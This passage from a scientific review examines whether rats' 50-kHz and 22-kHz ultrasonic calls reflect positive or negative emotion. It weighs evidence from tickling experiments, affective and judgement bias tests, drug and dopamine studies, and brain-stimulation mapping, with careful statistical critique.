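Sixteen is a small number of animals, so the true correlation could be some way from 0.89. The usual method of finding the range is Fisher's transformation, which converts a correlation r into a quantity z whose sampling error is easier to calculate:

z = ½ ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)]

With 16 rats, a correlation of r = 0.89 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.71 to 0.96. Fisher's transformation converts r to z = 1.42, with a standard error of 1/√(n − 3), or 0.28. Going 1.96 standard errors either side of z gives limits of 0.88 and 1.97, which are then converted back into correlations.

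Even the lower limit indicates a relationship strong enough to justify using calls to rank young male rats by how much they like a short tickling session, or to pick out those that probably don't enjoy it. By contrast, *Crying With Laughter* notes that people who describe themselves as extremely ticklish usually dislike being tickled, so the people who laugh most may enjoy it least.

Estimates for an individual rat are less certain. Predicting each rat's choice bias from its calls would give a typical error about 45% as large as guessing the group average for every rat. If the true correlation were at the lower limit of the interval, the error would be 71% as large. The correlation also can't be used to find the number of calls below which tickling becomes unpleasant.

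The interval accounts only for chance variation in which rats were sampled, not for whether the result would hold in another laboratory, strain or situation. The correlation also compares different rats, so it shows that rats that call more tend to value tickling more, but not that one rat feels better in a minute when it calls 50 times than in one when it calls 20 times. To test that, researchers could vary how they tickle the same rat and check whether its calls and its choice bias change together.

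### Judgement bias in tickled rats

People who are anxious or depressed tend to expect bad outcomes from ambiguous events, while people in a good mood are more optimistic. Researchers use judgement bias tests to look for the same effect in animals. Rygula and colleagues trained 26 male rats to respond to two tones, one at 2,000 hertz and one at 9,000. When a rat heard one tone, it could press the left lever to get sugar solution, and when it heard the other, it could press the right lever to prevent an electric shock. Which tone meant sugar varied between rats. Training continued until a rat had responded correctly to each tone more than 70% of the time for three days in a row.

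The experimenter then tickled each rat for 30 seconds on one day and only held it for 30 seconds on another. Immediately afterwards, the rat heard 20 repetitions of each familiar tone and 10 of a new tone at 5,000 hertz. Pressing the sugar lever for the new tone counted as optimistic, and pressing the shock-avoidance lever as pessimistic.

Overall, tickling did not make the rats significantly more optimistic. Rygula and colleagues then divided them into two groups of 13 by how much they had called. The high callers made more than 21 calls during tickling and averaged 60, while the low callers averaged 5. After tickling, the high callers were more optimistic than they were after being held (p = 0.010) and more optimistic than the low callers (p = 0.019). Their responses to the familiar tones did not change, so tickling had not simply made them keener on sugar or more inclined to press the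 left lever.

The paper treats the calls as an established measure of positive emotion and the lever presses as an effect of that emotion. The same data can also test the calls, because the rats whose judgement shifted after tickling were the ones that called. But this evidence is weaker than that from the affective bias test, because it depends on dividing the rats into subgroups after the main comparison found no effect. LaFollette and colleagues listed it as unreplicated in 2017. The division also groups a rat that called 22 times with one that called 134 times, but not with one that called 20 times, so it can show a difference between high and low callers but not whether calls increase with how good the rat feels. Later judgement bias work includes *Balancing consistency and flexibility*, in which the rats listen to recorded calls instead of being tickled.

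### Rats that like tickling and rats that call a lot

Rats differ greatly in how much they call when tickled. *Effects of reduced kinematic and social play experience on affective appraisal* reports 14 to 280 calls per session, with consistent differences between individuals, and *Crying With Laughter* mentions rats that make none. In *Odour conditioning of positive affective states*, the average rose from 83 calls a minute in the first tickling session to 233 in the fifth, but the rats that called most at the start still tended to call most at the end (r = 0.53).

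Rats that call a lot when tickled may enjoy it more than other rats do, or they may simply be more vocal. There is some evidence for the second possibility, since LaFollette and colleagues list experiments in which such rats also called more when exploring an open arena and after receiving amphetamine.

*Refinement of tickling protocols to improve positive animal welfare in laboratory rats*, a large experiment by Bombail, Brown and colleagues (2025), also suggests that vocal temperament matters. It was a registered report, so the researchers published their hypotheses and methods before they had results. They gave 128 young rats six daily sessions of 30 seconds. A quarter of the rats got only a motionless hand, and the rest got playful handling with no pins, one pin or four pins per session. After adjustment for treatment, sex and day, consistent differences between individuals accounted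 for 57% to 66% of the variation in calls.

They also recorded each rat for a minute before its session. The rats that called most in that minute tended to call most during the session too. But rats waiting for a motionless hand called about as much as rats waiting for play, so these early calls were not simply a response to the prospect of tickling. The arena may have excited the rats, since its bedding came from earlier play sessions, or some rats may call a lot wherever they are.

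Vocal temperament cannot easily explain the affective bias result, though, because a rat that calls a lot for reasons unrelated to how it feels has no reason to prefer the material it learned about after tickling. If such rats were common, they would have weakened the correlation. Enjoyment probably accounted for most of the differences between the 16 rats. But the correlation was very high for two behavioural measures, and the sample was small, so a replication could well find a lower correlation and a larger role for temperament.

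### Ears as a second measure

A silent physical sign of pleasure would be a useful check on the calls, particularly in quiet rats. Finlayson, Lampe and colleagues (2016), in *Facial Indicators of Positive Emotions in Rats*, looked for one by photographing 15 young males after tickling and, the next day, in an unfamiliar room with bursts of white noise. The rats averaged 116 calls containing trills in the tickling session and one in the noisy room.

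Scorers who did not know which session each photograph came from rated the ears as obviously pink in 72% of the tickling photographs and 7% of the others. The ears also pointed more to the side and back after tickling, at an average angle of 127 degrees compared with 112. Measurements of the eyes and eyebrows did not differ between the sessions, and signs of pain were absent or rare in both.

The tickled rats' ears may have been pink from exertion, since physical activity increases blood flow to the skin and the rats had just been wrestling with a hand. Exertion is less likely to explain the difference in ear position, but alert rats prick their ears forward, so that difference may mean that noise made the rats alert rather than that tickling pleased them. Finlayson and colleagues propose a better comparison, in which the experimenter touches the rat's neck and back in a way that elicits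 22-kHz calls, providing similar stimulation without the presumed pleasure.

The experiment also cannot serve as an independent check on the calls, because the researchers used calls to select both the rats and the photographs. They started with 75 rats, excluded those that resisted pinning or were slow to return to the hand, and kept the 15 that made the most 50-kHz calls and no 22-kHz calls. During the tickling session, they photographed each rat only while it was calling. The results therefore describe how rats look while calling. Photographs of tickled rats that stayed silent would show whether the ears change without the calls.

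### Females, other situations and 22-kHz calls

The affective bias test works in females. *Differences in how NMDA antagonists modulate negative affective biases in male rats* (May 2026) reports that earlier experiments with females and other strains gave results consistent with those from males when researchers altered the animals' state with drugs or social experiences. But nobody appears to have used the test to check what 50-kHz calls mean in females.

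Checking calls against choices matters because females call more than males. In Bombail and colleagues' experiment, females averaged 155 calls a minute and males 116. Females pinned once per session called more than those pinned four times, who did not call significantly more than females that experienced only a motionless hand. Males called about equally in all three kinds of play and less with the motionless hand. Bombail and colleagues conclude that females prefer tickling with little pinning, but no rat in the experiment chose between the methods. Females also called more than males at the motionless hand. They may have found even the motionless hand more rewarding, as Bombail and colleagues suggest, or they may call more at any given level of enjoyment. The difference between females pinned once and females pinned four times is better evidence of a preference because it compares animals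 of the same sex.

Bombail and colleagues also found that rats that called more on the last day spent somewhat less time near the walls of an open arena, a sign of lower anxiety, and had slightly lower levels of stress-hormone products in their droppings. But females called more and had lower values on both measures, so the difference between the sexes could produce these weak correlations even if calls and stress were unrelated within each sex.

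There is even less evidence outside tickling. In *The use of ball pits and playpens*, Hinchcliffe, Jackson and Robinson (2022) recorded 50-kHz calls from male rats with access to these enclosures and, based on the 2020 tickling experiment, interpreted the calls as a sign of positive affect. That is a reasonable hypothesis, but a rat may call for different reasons when tickled and when exploring a ball pit. The 2020 paper recommended using the affective bias test to check whether its result extends to play between juveniles, mating and aggression, but no published study appears to have done this.

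There also appears to be no equivalent test for 22-kHz calls. The closest is an experiment by Burgdorf, Knutson and Panksepp (2001), in *Evaluation of rat ultrasonic vocalizations as predictors of the conditioned aversive effects*. They gave rats high doses of naloxone, which blocks opioid receptors, or lithium chloride, which causes nausea, in one compartment of a cage. When later confined to that compartment, these rats made more calls near 20 kHz and fewer 50-kHz calls than rats that had received an inactive injection there. The rats had learned to associate the compartment with the drug's effects, so this is better evidence than counting calls during an unpleasant event. But the experiment compares groups, so it cannot show whether the rats that called most disliked the compartment most.

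The affective bias test could show whether calling tracks what a rat values. Each rat would learn about one material after an unpleasant event and another after a neutral one, and researchers would check whether the rats that made the most 22-kHz calls avoided the first material most strongly. The event would have to be unpleasant enough that many of the rats made long calls, but mild enough that they would still dig for food soon afterwards.

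## Drug studies: dopamine, acetylcholine, opioids and anxiety drugs

Drugs offer another way to test whether the calls reflect affect, because researchers can tell whether a rat values a drug without using its calls, by seeing whether it presses a lever to get the drug or comes to prefer a place where it has received it. If the calls do reflect affect, rewarding drugs should increase 50-kHz calls and aversive drugs should increase 22-kHz calls. Blocking the transmitter through which a drug works should also cancel the drug's effect on the calls.

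Most of the drug studies concern the mesolimbic dopamine system, whose neurons run from the ventral tegmental area (VTA) in the midbrain to the nucleus accumbens and other parts of the forebrain. Amphetamine and cocaine both raise dopamine in the accumbens. Rats will work to get either drug, and people take both for pleasure.

### Amphetamine

Burgdorf, Knutson and colleagues (2001), in *Nucleus accumbens amphetamine microinjections unconditionally elicit 50-kHz ultrasonic vocalizations in rats*, injected amphetamine directly into the nucleus accumbens. The rats made 50-kHz calls even though they had not learned to associate anything with the drug. Burgdorf, Wood and colleagues (2007), in *Neurobiology of 50-kHz ultrasonic vocalizations in rats*, reported that calls increased about 35-fold after injections into the shell, one of the two main parts of the accumbens. Thompson, Leonard and Brudzynski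 (2006), in *Amphetamine-induced 50 kHz calls from rat nucleus accumbens*, mapped the response and found fewer calls after injections into the other part, the core. Because such small injections act locally, amphetamine's effects on the heart and muscles are unlikely to explain the calls.

The accumbens also contributes to calling when amphetamine reaches the whole brain. In *Nucleus Accumbens Chemogenetic Inhibition Suppresses Amphetamine-Induced Ultrasonic Vocalizations in Male and Female Rats*, Lawson, Flores and colleagues (2021) gave rats 2 mg/kg of the drug and suppressed the resulting calls by temporarily inhibiting accumbens neurons.

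Scardochio (2015), in *Investigation of the relationships between rat ultrasonic vocalizations, reward and dopamine transmission*, tested five doses of amphetamine from 0.1 to 4 mg/kg. Only the three highest doses increased calling, and the dose-response curve was an upside-down U. A rat on a very high dose may therefore call less than one on a moderate dose, and we can't tell from the calls alone which feels better.

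Differences between rats are more informative. Scardochio cites a 2013 experiment by Ahrens and colleagues in which rats that called more after an amphetamine injection formed a stronger preference for the place where they had received the drug. This is the same kind of evidence as the link between calls and choices in tickled rats, but the experiment involved no play or tickling.

Rats on amphetamine also call when no other rat can hear them. Wright, Deng and Clarke (2012), in *Failure of rewarding and locomotor stimulant doses of morphine*, tested 24 male rats both alone and with a cage mate. Amphetamine at 1 mg/kg increased calling in both conditions, although each rat called more with a cage mate. A companion therefore encourages calling but isn't necessary for it, which fits better with the idea that 50-kHz calls express a state than with the idea that they are purely messages to other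 rats. But amphetamine might also drive the vocal system directly, in which case the calls would be a poor measure of how the rat feels.

### Blocking and stimulating dopamine receptors

To test whether the calls depend on dopamine, Burgdorf and colleagues gave adult female rats flupenthixol, which blocks both main families of dopamine receptor (D1 and D2). They chose rats that made more than 50 calls in two minutes of tickling. Each rat received 0.8 mg/kg of flupenthixol on one day and an inactive injection on another, two and a half hours before being tickled. In the 18 rats analysed, the drug reduced FM 50-kHz calls (t = 2.34, p < 0.05) but did not significantly change flat calls or 22-kHz calls. It also reduced FM calls evoked by electrical brain stimulation in eight rats.

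Flupenthixol also made the tickled rats move much less (t = 6.47, p < 0.0001), so they might have called less because they were sluggish. But when the same researchers damaged the VTA with electric current, FM calls fell while movement stayed about the same. Sluggishness is therefore unlikely to fully explain why the rats called less on flupenthixol.

For comparison, the researchers gave 20 rats diphenhydramine, an antihistamine that causes drowsiness, at 40 mg/kg. It reduced FM calls (t = 3.19, p < 0.005), although it does not work by blocking dopamine receptors, and it also reduced 22-kHz calls. A fall in calling is therefore hard to interpret, because many drugs may cause one. Flupenthixol differed in that it reduced only FM calls, although there were few flat and 22-kHz calls to reduce.

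Scardochio found that drugs that selectively stimulate D1-like, D2/D3 or D3 dopamine receptors reduced calling, whether given alone or in combination. They also reduced the calls that rats made on amphetamine. These results suggest that extra dopamine signalling is not enough to cause the calls. However, other laboratories have reported more calls after apomorphine, which stimulates several types of dopamine receptor at once, so the results depend on the drug and perhaps on the procedure.

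Scardochio suggested an explanation. Dopamine neurons release some of their dopamine in short bursts, which the calls may require, and a drug that stimulates the receptors continuously would hide these bursts. To test this, Scardochio measured dopamine in the accumbens of freely moving rats on amphetamine. The drug made the bursts larger and the rats called more, as expected, but more than 95% of the calls did not coincide with a burst. The number of calls also did not correlate with the size, length or frequency of the bursts. Dopamine transmission seems necessary for 50-kHz calls, but a call does not indicate that dopamine is surging in the accumbens at that moment.

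### An opioid injected into the midbrain

Opioids are the other main class of drugs that produce euphoria in people. They act partly through mu-opioid receptors, and stimulating these receptors in the VTA can be rewarding. Burgdorf and colleagues used DAMGO, a compound that selectively stimulates mu-opioid receptors, to test whether the rats that called more on the drug were also the ones that liked it.

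The researchers injected 100 nanograms of DAMGO into the VTA of female rats and confined each rat to the white side of a two-sided box for 30 minutes. On another day, each rat received salt water and spent 30 minutes on the black side. After this single training session on each side, the rats could move freely between the two, and the researchers compared how long the rats spent on the white side with how long they had spent there before training.

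The researchers classed a rat as a "vocalizer" if it made at least twice as many 50-kHz calls on DAMGO as on salt water in the first five minutes, or more calls on DAMGO in both the first and second five minutes. Injections reached the VTA in 18 rats, and the reported statistics cover 17 of them. The six vocalizers spent more time on the white side after training (t = 3.0, p < 0.05), but the other 11 rats did not (t = 0.2).

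This result is useful because all the rats received the same drug at the same dose, and the calls helped identify which of them found it rewarding. But a significant result in one group and a non-significant result in another don't prove that the groups differ. If the change in time varied about equally in both groups, a direct comparison calculated from the published statistics gives t = 2.29 (p ≈ 0.04). This is modest evidence, because there were only six vocalizers and rats could qualify as vocalizers by meeting either of two conditions.

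Needle position may also explain the split. The study included any rat whose injection site lay at least partly inside the VTA. If only some of the VTA responds to DAMGO, a slightly misplaced injection would produce neither calls nor a preference. The experiment would then link calls to reward mainly by showing that both depend on the same small region, and would be weaker evidence that rats that enjoy a drug more also call more.

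### Rewarding drugs that do not increase calls

Wright and colleagues expected morphine, which also stimulates mu-opioid receptors, to increase FM calls, particularly trills, but it did not. In their first experiment, 1 mg/kg initially reduced calling, but this effect wore off by the third test. In later sessions with the same 24 rats, 3 mg/kg reduced calling whether a rat was alone or with its cage mate.

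A sedated rat might be too drowsy to call, so the researchers also measured how far the rats moved. Both doses made them move more and call less, and the higher dose almost abolished calling, so sedation can't explain the result. The drop in calls despite more movement also helps to address the concern that active rats might seem to call more because their movements make ultrasonic noise.

The next experiment tested whether rats found these doses rewarding. Another 24 rats received morphine on one floor texture and salt water on another, four times each, with 12 rats at each dose. Given a free choice, they preferred the morphine floor at both 1 mg/kg (t = 5.94, p < 0.001) and 3 mg/kg (t = 2.71, p < 0.05). They did not call more on morphine during training, or when later confined to the morphine floor without the drug. If anything, morphine tended to reduce calling during training, so a large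 increase is unlikely to have been missed because the groups were small. The same rats called much more on amphetamine a week later. A third experiment, in which the researchers recorded the calls and choices of 16 rats in the same cage, had the same result.

Morphine is not the only exception. In *Pharmacological characterization of 50-kHz ultrasonic vocalizations in rats*, Simola, Fenu and colleagues (2012) gave adult male rats single injections of five drugs that can be rewarding.

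| Drug | Dose (mg/kg) | Total number of 50-kHz calls |
|---|---|---|
| Amphetamine | 2 | Increased |
| Methylphenidate | 2.5 to 10 | Increased |
| MDMA (ecstasy) | 5 to 15 | Not increased |
| Morphine | 1 to 5 | Not increased |
| Nicotine | 0.1 to 0.4 | Not increased |

The three drugs that did not raise the total number of calls did change the sound of the calls and the numbers of particular subtypes. But a researcher who used the total to screen for rewarding drugs would have missed three out of five. Scardochio notes that alcohol is another rewarding drug that does not bring out the calls, and that rats also make 50-kHz calls during morphine withdrawal, which is presumably unpleasant.

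Amphetamine and methylphenidate both act mainly by increasing dopamine and the related transmitter noradrenaline, so the calls may reflect dopamine rather than reward in general. That doesn't fully explain the morphine results, because morphine also raises dopamine in the accumbens shell at doses rats will work for. Perhaps morphine is rewarding but also suppresses calling through a separate mechanism. For example, opioids slow breathing, and rats need airflow to call.

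The effect of repeated doses fits this explanation. Rats with long experience of morphine call more after an injection, with more trills and fewer flat calls. Nausea does not seem to have caused their earlier silence, because an anti-nausea drug made no difference. Either the suppression wears off and reveals an existing response, or the rats come to value morphine more. In both cases, a rat that stays quiet after its first dose may still have found the drug rewarding.

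### Rats that give themselves cocaine and heroin

In *Alternating self-administration sessions of cocaine and heroin impact drug-related motivation and vocalisations*, Adamatzky, Collins and colleagues (2025) let rats control when they received a drug, unlike in the experiments described so far. Male rats pressed one lever for cocaine on some days and a different lever for heroin on others, in three-hour sessions. Each press delivered 250 micrograms of cocaine or 50 micrograms of heroin per kilogram of body weight through a tube into a vein. The first phase had six sessions with each drug and provided data from 22 rats.

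The rats took more of both drugs over successive sessions, but they did not make more 50-kHz calls. Within a session, they took the most drug and made the most calls in the first ten minutes. No group pressed for saline, so it is unclear whether the drug caused these early calls. They may have had little to do with the drug itself, because rats often call a lot when they first enter a cage, and these rats had reason to expect a drug there.

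Next, the researchers lowered the dose per press over seven sessions with each drug, down to 8 micrograms of cocaine and 1.6 of heroin. As the heroin dose fell, the rats pressed more often, apparently to make up for the weaker infusions, but their FM calls fell and then levelled off. Calls also fell as the cocaine dose fell. In this experiment, calling tracked the dose per press more closely than it tracked how much the rats pressed. However, the doses only went down, so calling might have declined over those two weeks for other reasons.

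In the last phase, each infusion required more presses than the one before, and the researchers recorded the point at which each rat stopped pressing. This breaking point is a standard measure of how much an animal wants a drug. It did not correlate with a rat's calls in either heroin or cocaine sessions. Naltrexone, which blocks opioid receptors, lowered the breaking point for heroin and reduced 50-kHz calls in heroin sessions, but did not significantly affect either measure for cocaine. The next day, after a salt-water injection, the rats' FM calls were still low, although their breaking point for heroin was no longer clearly below its earlier level.

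Only nine or ten rats provided data per drug in this phase, so a moderate correlation could have gone undetected. Still, Adamatzky and colleagues found that calls and effort did not correspond in any of the three phases. They inferred that a rat's motivation to take a drug does not always change along with its affective state. That inference assumes that the calls measure affect, which is the point in question. A more cautious reading is that 50-kHz calls do not simply measure how hard a rat will work for a drug.

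### Wanting a reward and enjoying it

The neuroscientist Kent Berridge distinguishes between "wanting" and "liking". Wanting makes an animal approach a reward and work for it, while liking is the pleasure of getting it. The two usually occur together, but one can occur without the other, as when an addict craves a drug that no longer gives much pleasure. Lever presses and approach speed mainly measure wanting. To measure liking, Berridge and others film rats' faces as sugar solution enters their mouths and count movements such as lip licking, which human babies also make when they taste something sweet.

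In Berridge's view, dopamine produces wanting but not liking. In *Incentive Sensitization by Previous Amphetamine Exposure*, Wyvell and Berridge (2001) gave rats repeated doses of amphetamine and later tested them without the drug. A cue for sugar then made the rats press a lever for it unusually often. In an experiment published in 2000, the same researchers injected amphetamine into the rats' accumbens and saw a similar burst of pressing, but the rats' facial reactions showed no greater liking for the sugar.

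Amphetamine injected into the nucleus accumbens is one of the most effective known ways to make a rat produce 50-kHz calls, and it seems to increase wanting without increasing liking. This is a serious problem for the usual interpretation of the calls as expressions of pleasure, because they would increase in the same way if they expressed desire instead.

The effects of repeated amphetamine raise the same difficulty. Ahrens, Ma and colleagues (2008), in *Repeated Intravenous Amphetamine Exposure*, found that rats made more trills as they received more doses, and that this increase lasted. In *Inter-individual diversity and intra-individual stability of amphetamine-induced sensitization of frequency-modulated 50-kHz vocalization*, 22 rats made very few FM calls in the ten minutes before each of their first two injections but many more before later ones. These calls could not reflect enjoyment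 of the drug they were about to receive. Buck, Vendruscolo and colleagues (2013), in *Dopamine D1 and μ-opioid receptor antagonism blocks anticipatory 50 kHz ultrasonic vocalizations*, stopped rats from calling at cues for tasty food by blocking either D1 or mu-opioid receptors, so anticipatory calls depend on the same transmitters as drug-induced ones.

Differences between rats also provide evidence. When a lever or light signals food, some rats go to the signal and others go to where the food will arrive. Researchers take going to the signal as a sign that it has become "wanted" in its own right. Scardochio cites work in which rats that approached the signal made more 50-kHz calls, and in which such rats called more after cocaine.

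Burgdorf and Moskal (2009), in *Frequency modulated 50 kHz ultrasonic vocalizations reflect a positive emotional state*, reject the idea that 50-kHz calls reflect wanting without positive affect. They point out that people feel good when they expect a reward. That may be true of rats too, but craving can also be unpleasant, so the human evidence doesn't settle the matter. Their stronger argument is that when an expected reward stops coming, a rat often seeks it even harder for a while, yet its 50-kHz calls fall and its 22-kHz calls rise. If 50-kHz calls measured only the strength of wanting, they should have stayed high.

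Hunger gives a similar result. Scardochio describes work in which food-deprived rats, which presumably wanted food more, made fewer 50-kHz calls, while well-fed rats kept calling even though they sought and ate little. Rats that pressed harder for weaker heroin also called less, so in each case calls decreased while the rats kept up or increased their efforts.

On their own, the dopamine experiments show only that FM calls depend on a system that makes animals pursue rewards, which is evidence of wanting rather than pleasure. Burgdorf and Moskal note that dopamine and natural opioids in the accumbens also increase during unpleasant events, so activity in these systems isn't a clear sign of pleasure. But they also cite evidence that, in people, the euphoria from amphetamine increases with its effect on dopamine in the accumbens, and that dopamine blockers can dull the pleasure of stimulants.

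The experiments with hunger, missing rewards and weaker heroin make it unlikely that the calls measure only wanting, but none of them measured liking. Pleasant expectation would explain most of the results at least as well as enjoyment of the reward. Such expectation is still a positive state, but if it causes the calls, a rat might call a great deal for something it turns out not to enjoy. Researchers could test this by recording calls and facial reactions to sugar in the same rats, under drugs known to change only wanting or only liking.

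### Acetylcholine and 22-kHz calls

Researchers give acetylcholine a similar role in explaining 22-kHz calls. Brudzynski and his co-workers injected carbachol, a drug that mimics acetylcholine, into the hypothalamus and neighbouring regions of rats' brains. The rats made long 22-kHz calls although nothing in the cage threatened them, and drugs that block muscarinic receptors, one family of acetylcholine receptors, prevented this response. Burgdorf and Moskal describe carbachol as the best way to elicit these calls and report that it also makes cats and squirrel monkeys vocalize.

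In *Ultrasonic calls of rats as indicator variables of negative or positive states*, Brudzynski (2007) used this and related work to build a theory of how the brain produces the two opposing states and their calls. Two sets of neurons run upwards from the brainstem. One releases acetylcholine and produces the negative state, and the other releases dopamine and produces the positive one. Each system inhibits the other, so, in this theory, a rat can signal only one state at a time.

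The carbachol experiments show that acetylcholine can set off the calls, but they are weaker evidence that the rat feels bad. A drug might trigger alarm calls without causing fear, just as some neurological patients laugh without feeling amused. Carbachol is also not always aversive. Ikemoto and Wise reported in 2002 that rats work to receive it in the rear part of the VTA. This is compatible with Brudzynski's theory, which attributes the negative state only to the relevant part of the acetylcholine system. To test the theory properly, researchers would inject carbachol where it produces 22-kHz calls and check whether each rat later avoided the place where it had received the injection.

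If dopamine holds the acetylcholine system in check, as the balance theory proposes, blocking dopamine should increase 22-kHz calls. When Burgdorf and colleagues blocked dopamine with flupenthixol, FM calls fell, but 22-kHz calls did not rise significantly. Tickling may have been too mild to engage the negative system. The effects of diphenhydramine fit the theory only partly. The drug blocks muscarinic receptors as well as histamine receptors, which would explain why 22-kHz calls fell, but the theory does not explain why 50-kHz calls also fell.

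Aversive drugs provide more direct evidence about how the rat feels. Burgdorf and Moskal report that, in the 2001 experiment with naloxone and lithium chloride, the rate of calls near 20 kHz correlated with how strongly the drugs made rats avoid the compartment where they received them. We would expect this correlation if the calls reflect a negative state, but it may mean only that the drugs that caused more avoidance also caused more calls.

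### Drugs that reduce anxiety

If 22-kHz calls express something like anxiety, drugs that relieve anxiety in people should reduce these calls. Burgdorf and Moskal report that benzodiazepines, such as diazepam (Valium), and antidepressants both do. Both kinds of drug also reduce the calls of pups separated from the nest. *Ultrasonic Communication in Rats* cites several experiments in which anxiety-reducing drugs made adult rats call less.

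These findings support the usual interpretation, but less strongly than they seem to. Benzodiazepines also sedate animals and relax their muscles, so a treated rat may call less even if it is just as frightened. Diphenhydramine illustrates the problem because it reduced both 22-kHz and FM 50-kHz calls. A drug that specifically relieved a negative state should reduce 22-kHz calls and leave FM 50-kHz calls unchanged or even increase them.

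Pharmacologists have also long used a drop in shock-induced calls to identify drugs that relieve anxiety. It would therefore be circular to treat the same drop as evidence that the calls measure anxiety, unless the drug is known to work in patients. Benzodiazepines are known to work, so they are a fair test. With a new compound tested only in rats, fewer calls may mean less anxiety, less energy or a weaker voice.

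### Rapastinel

Burgdorf and Moskal hoped that studying 50-kHz calls would lead to new antidepressants. People who often experience positive emotions are less likely to become depressed after a setback. The two researchers argued that finding out which molecules increase FM calls in rats might lead to drugs that give people the same protection.

Moskal pursued this commercially by founding Naurex, which developed rapastinel, a small peptide first called GLYX-13. Rapastinel acts on NMDA receptors, which respond to the transmitter glutamate. Burgdorf, Moskal and their co-workers used the 50-kHz calls of tickled rats as one measure of its effects. The drug company Allergan bought Naurex in 2015 for $560 million. In March 2019, Allergan announced the results of three phase 3 trials, the large trials that precede approval. In patients with major depression who were already taking an antidepressant,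 adding rapastinel worked no better than adding a placebo.

Rapastinel's failure in patients is only weak evidence against the calls as a measure of affect. To succeed, the drug would have needed to improve how rats feel, do the same in people, and relieve depression that existing drugs had not. The calls bear only on how the rats feel. They could have measured that accurately even though the drug failed in patients, as many drugs do after promising work in animals. For the same reason, a successful trial would have been only weak evidence in their favour. The failure does undermine the use of 50-kHz calls to predict which drugs will help depressed people.

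Moskal's commercial interest matters more for the rest of the evidence, because he is an author of several of the experiments that support reading 50-kHz calls as positive affect, including the work with DAMGO and flupenthixol and the 2017 experiment on tickling and stress. He stood to gain if other scientists accepted the calls as a guide to antidepressant effects. This does not make those results wrong, but it is a reason to give extra weight to findings from other laboratories, including both the close match between calls and choices in tickled rats and the failure of morphine to make rats call.

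## Brain stimulation, lesions and recordings

In 2007, Burgdorf and colleagues, again including Moskal, reported the main experiment on whether rats want the brain stimulation that makes them call. The same paper includes their work with DAMGO and flupenthixol. Electric current has two advantages over a drug: it starts and stops within a fraction of a second, and a rat with a lever can show whether it wants more.

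### Mapping the sites that make rats call

The researchers implanted electrodes in 47 adult female rats, aiming at regions that earlier work had linked to reward. At least a week later, an experimenter gave each rat three ten-second bursts of current, half an hour apart. The current was 120 microamps at 60 Hz, settings that maximize dopamine release when applied to the ventral tegmental area. They also raised the current in small steps from 5 microamps until the rat called, turned or began to eat. They counted a rat's 50-kHz calls as repeatable if more than one stimulation produced them.

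In a separate test, each press of a lever gave the rat a burst of electrical brain stimulation lasting up to half a second. The experimenters trained the rats to approach the lever and raised the current every three minutes until the rats pressed vigorously, defined as at least three times a minute. Without reward, rats pressed about 0.4 times a minute.

Rats called when stimulated in the prefrontal cortex, nucleus accumbens, ventral pallidum, lateral preoptic area, lateral hypothalamus, VTA and raphe nuclei. These regions form a chain from the front of the brain to the brainstem, and rats self-stimulate more vigorously there than anywhere else. All 26 rats with repeatable calls also pressed a lever to receive current, and 81% of the rats that pressed the lever called. The paper does not print the full table, but these figures imply the following one.

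| Derived from the published figures | Repeatable 50-kHz calls | No repeatable calls | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-stimulated | 26 | 6 | 32 |
| Did not self-stimulate | 0 | 15 | 15 |
| Total | 26 | 21 | 47 |

The derived counts reproduce the paper's chi-squared statistic of 27.28, so they are almost certainly right.

As a sign of rewarding stimulation, the calls had a sensitivity of 81% (26 of 32; 95% exact confidence interval 64% to 93%) and a specificity of 100% (15 of 15). Fifteen rats are too few to establish that false alarms are rare, because the 95% exact interval for the false-positive rate runs from zero to about 22%. If 22% of rats with unrewarding electrodes called, about one in 40 samples of 15 would still include no rats that called.

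With a false-positive rate of 22%, a call would still usually indicate reward in this experiment, because about two thirds of the electrodes were rewarding. If only a tenth were rewarding, a call would indicate reward less than a third of the time.

### Whether the current drives the calls directly

The table is limited by the choice of sites, because the researchers aimed at reward regions and so had little chance of finding a place where current produces calls without reward. The 15 rats that did not press are also a weak comparison. Some of their electrodes may have missed their targets or had little effect on the brain, and an electrode that has no effect produces neither calls nor lever presses. A stronger test would use current that excites rats without rewarding them. Burgdorf and colleagues looked for turning and eating during stimulation, but they do not report how many of the 15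 rats did either.

Current also excites nerve fibres that pass the electrode. If some of those fibres lead to the brain's vocal system, the rat might call as a reflex rather than because of how it feels. In *Cortical circuits modulate mouse social vocalizations*, 23 male mice with their heads held still made no spontaneous ultrasonic calls in 61 hours of recording, but applying current to one spot in the anterior cingulate cortex made mice call.

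Two findings count against a purely mechanical explanation in rats. Flupenthixol, which blocks dopamine receptors, reduced the calls that stimulation evoked, and it should matter less if the current acts directly on vocal fibres. The neuroscientist Uwe Jürgens had also found a similar pattern in squirrel monkeys, which tended to self-stimulate at the sites where stimulation evoked trills, in many of the regions that Burgdorf and colleagues tested in rats. Neither finding rules out direct activation at some of the 26 sites.

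The table also compares brain sites and does not show how calling changed over time. The lever and the stimulator were so noisy that the researchers could not count calls while the rats were pressing. They could not tell whether a rat kept calling for as long as it worked for the current.

### When rats keep pressing but stop calling

Paul Clarke's laboratory in Montreal studied this question with colleagues at Concordia University. In *The Effects of Electrical and Optical Stimulation of Midbrain Dopaminergic Neurons*, Scardochio, Trujillo-Pisanty and colleagues (2015) first stimulated the bundle of fibres connecting the midbrain and forebrain. Three rats began to make 50-kHz calls about one second after the current started, and dopamine rose in the accumbens at about the same time. But 32% of the stimulations released dopamine without increasing the calls. A stronger current, tested in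 one rat, also produced 22-kHz calls.

The second experiment used optogenetics, in which a virus makes chosen neurons sensitive to light. Only dopamine neurons in the midbrain responded to the light, so the method avoids the problem of current spreading to passing fibres. The researchers excluded three of the seven rats because those rats called little or not at all. In some two-hour sessions, a rat could press a lever for one second of light about every 20 seconds. In others, the light came on without a lever press.

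At first the rats called about as often as rats given amphetamine, and almost half the calls were trills. Within 30 minutes they had almost stopped calling, but they kept pressing the lever steadily and tended to press faster over the full two hours.

Scardochio and colleagues considered several mundane explanations. Fatigue of the larynx is unlikely, because rats on amphetamine can make more than 50 calls a minute for at least an hour. The light probably still affected the neurons, since the rats still worked for it. They also weren't pressing out of habit, because four other rats promptly stopped pressing when the researchers switched off the laser and started again when it came back on.

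If the calls express pleasure, the rats may have kept wanting the light after they stopped enjoying it, a distinction Berridge draws between wanting and liking. A simpler explanation is that some of the early calls may have been a response to entering the cage, which can't be ruled out because every session included the light. Under either explanation, the 81% sensitivity from the mapping experiment applies only to brief stimulation. When a rat is in its second hour of working for a reward, the absence of calls is very weak evidence about whether the reward still matters to it.

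### Damaging the ventral tegmental area

Stimulating a brain region can show that activity there is enough to produce calls. Researchers have to damage the region or switch it off to find out whether the calls depend on it.

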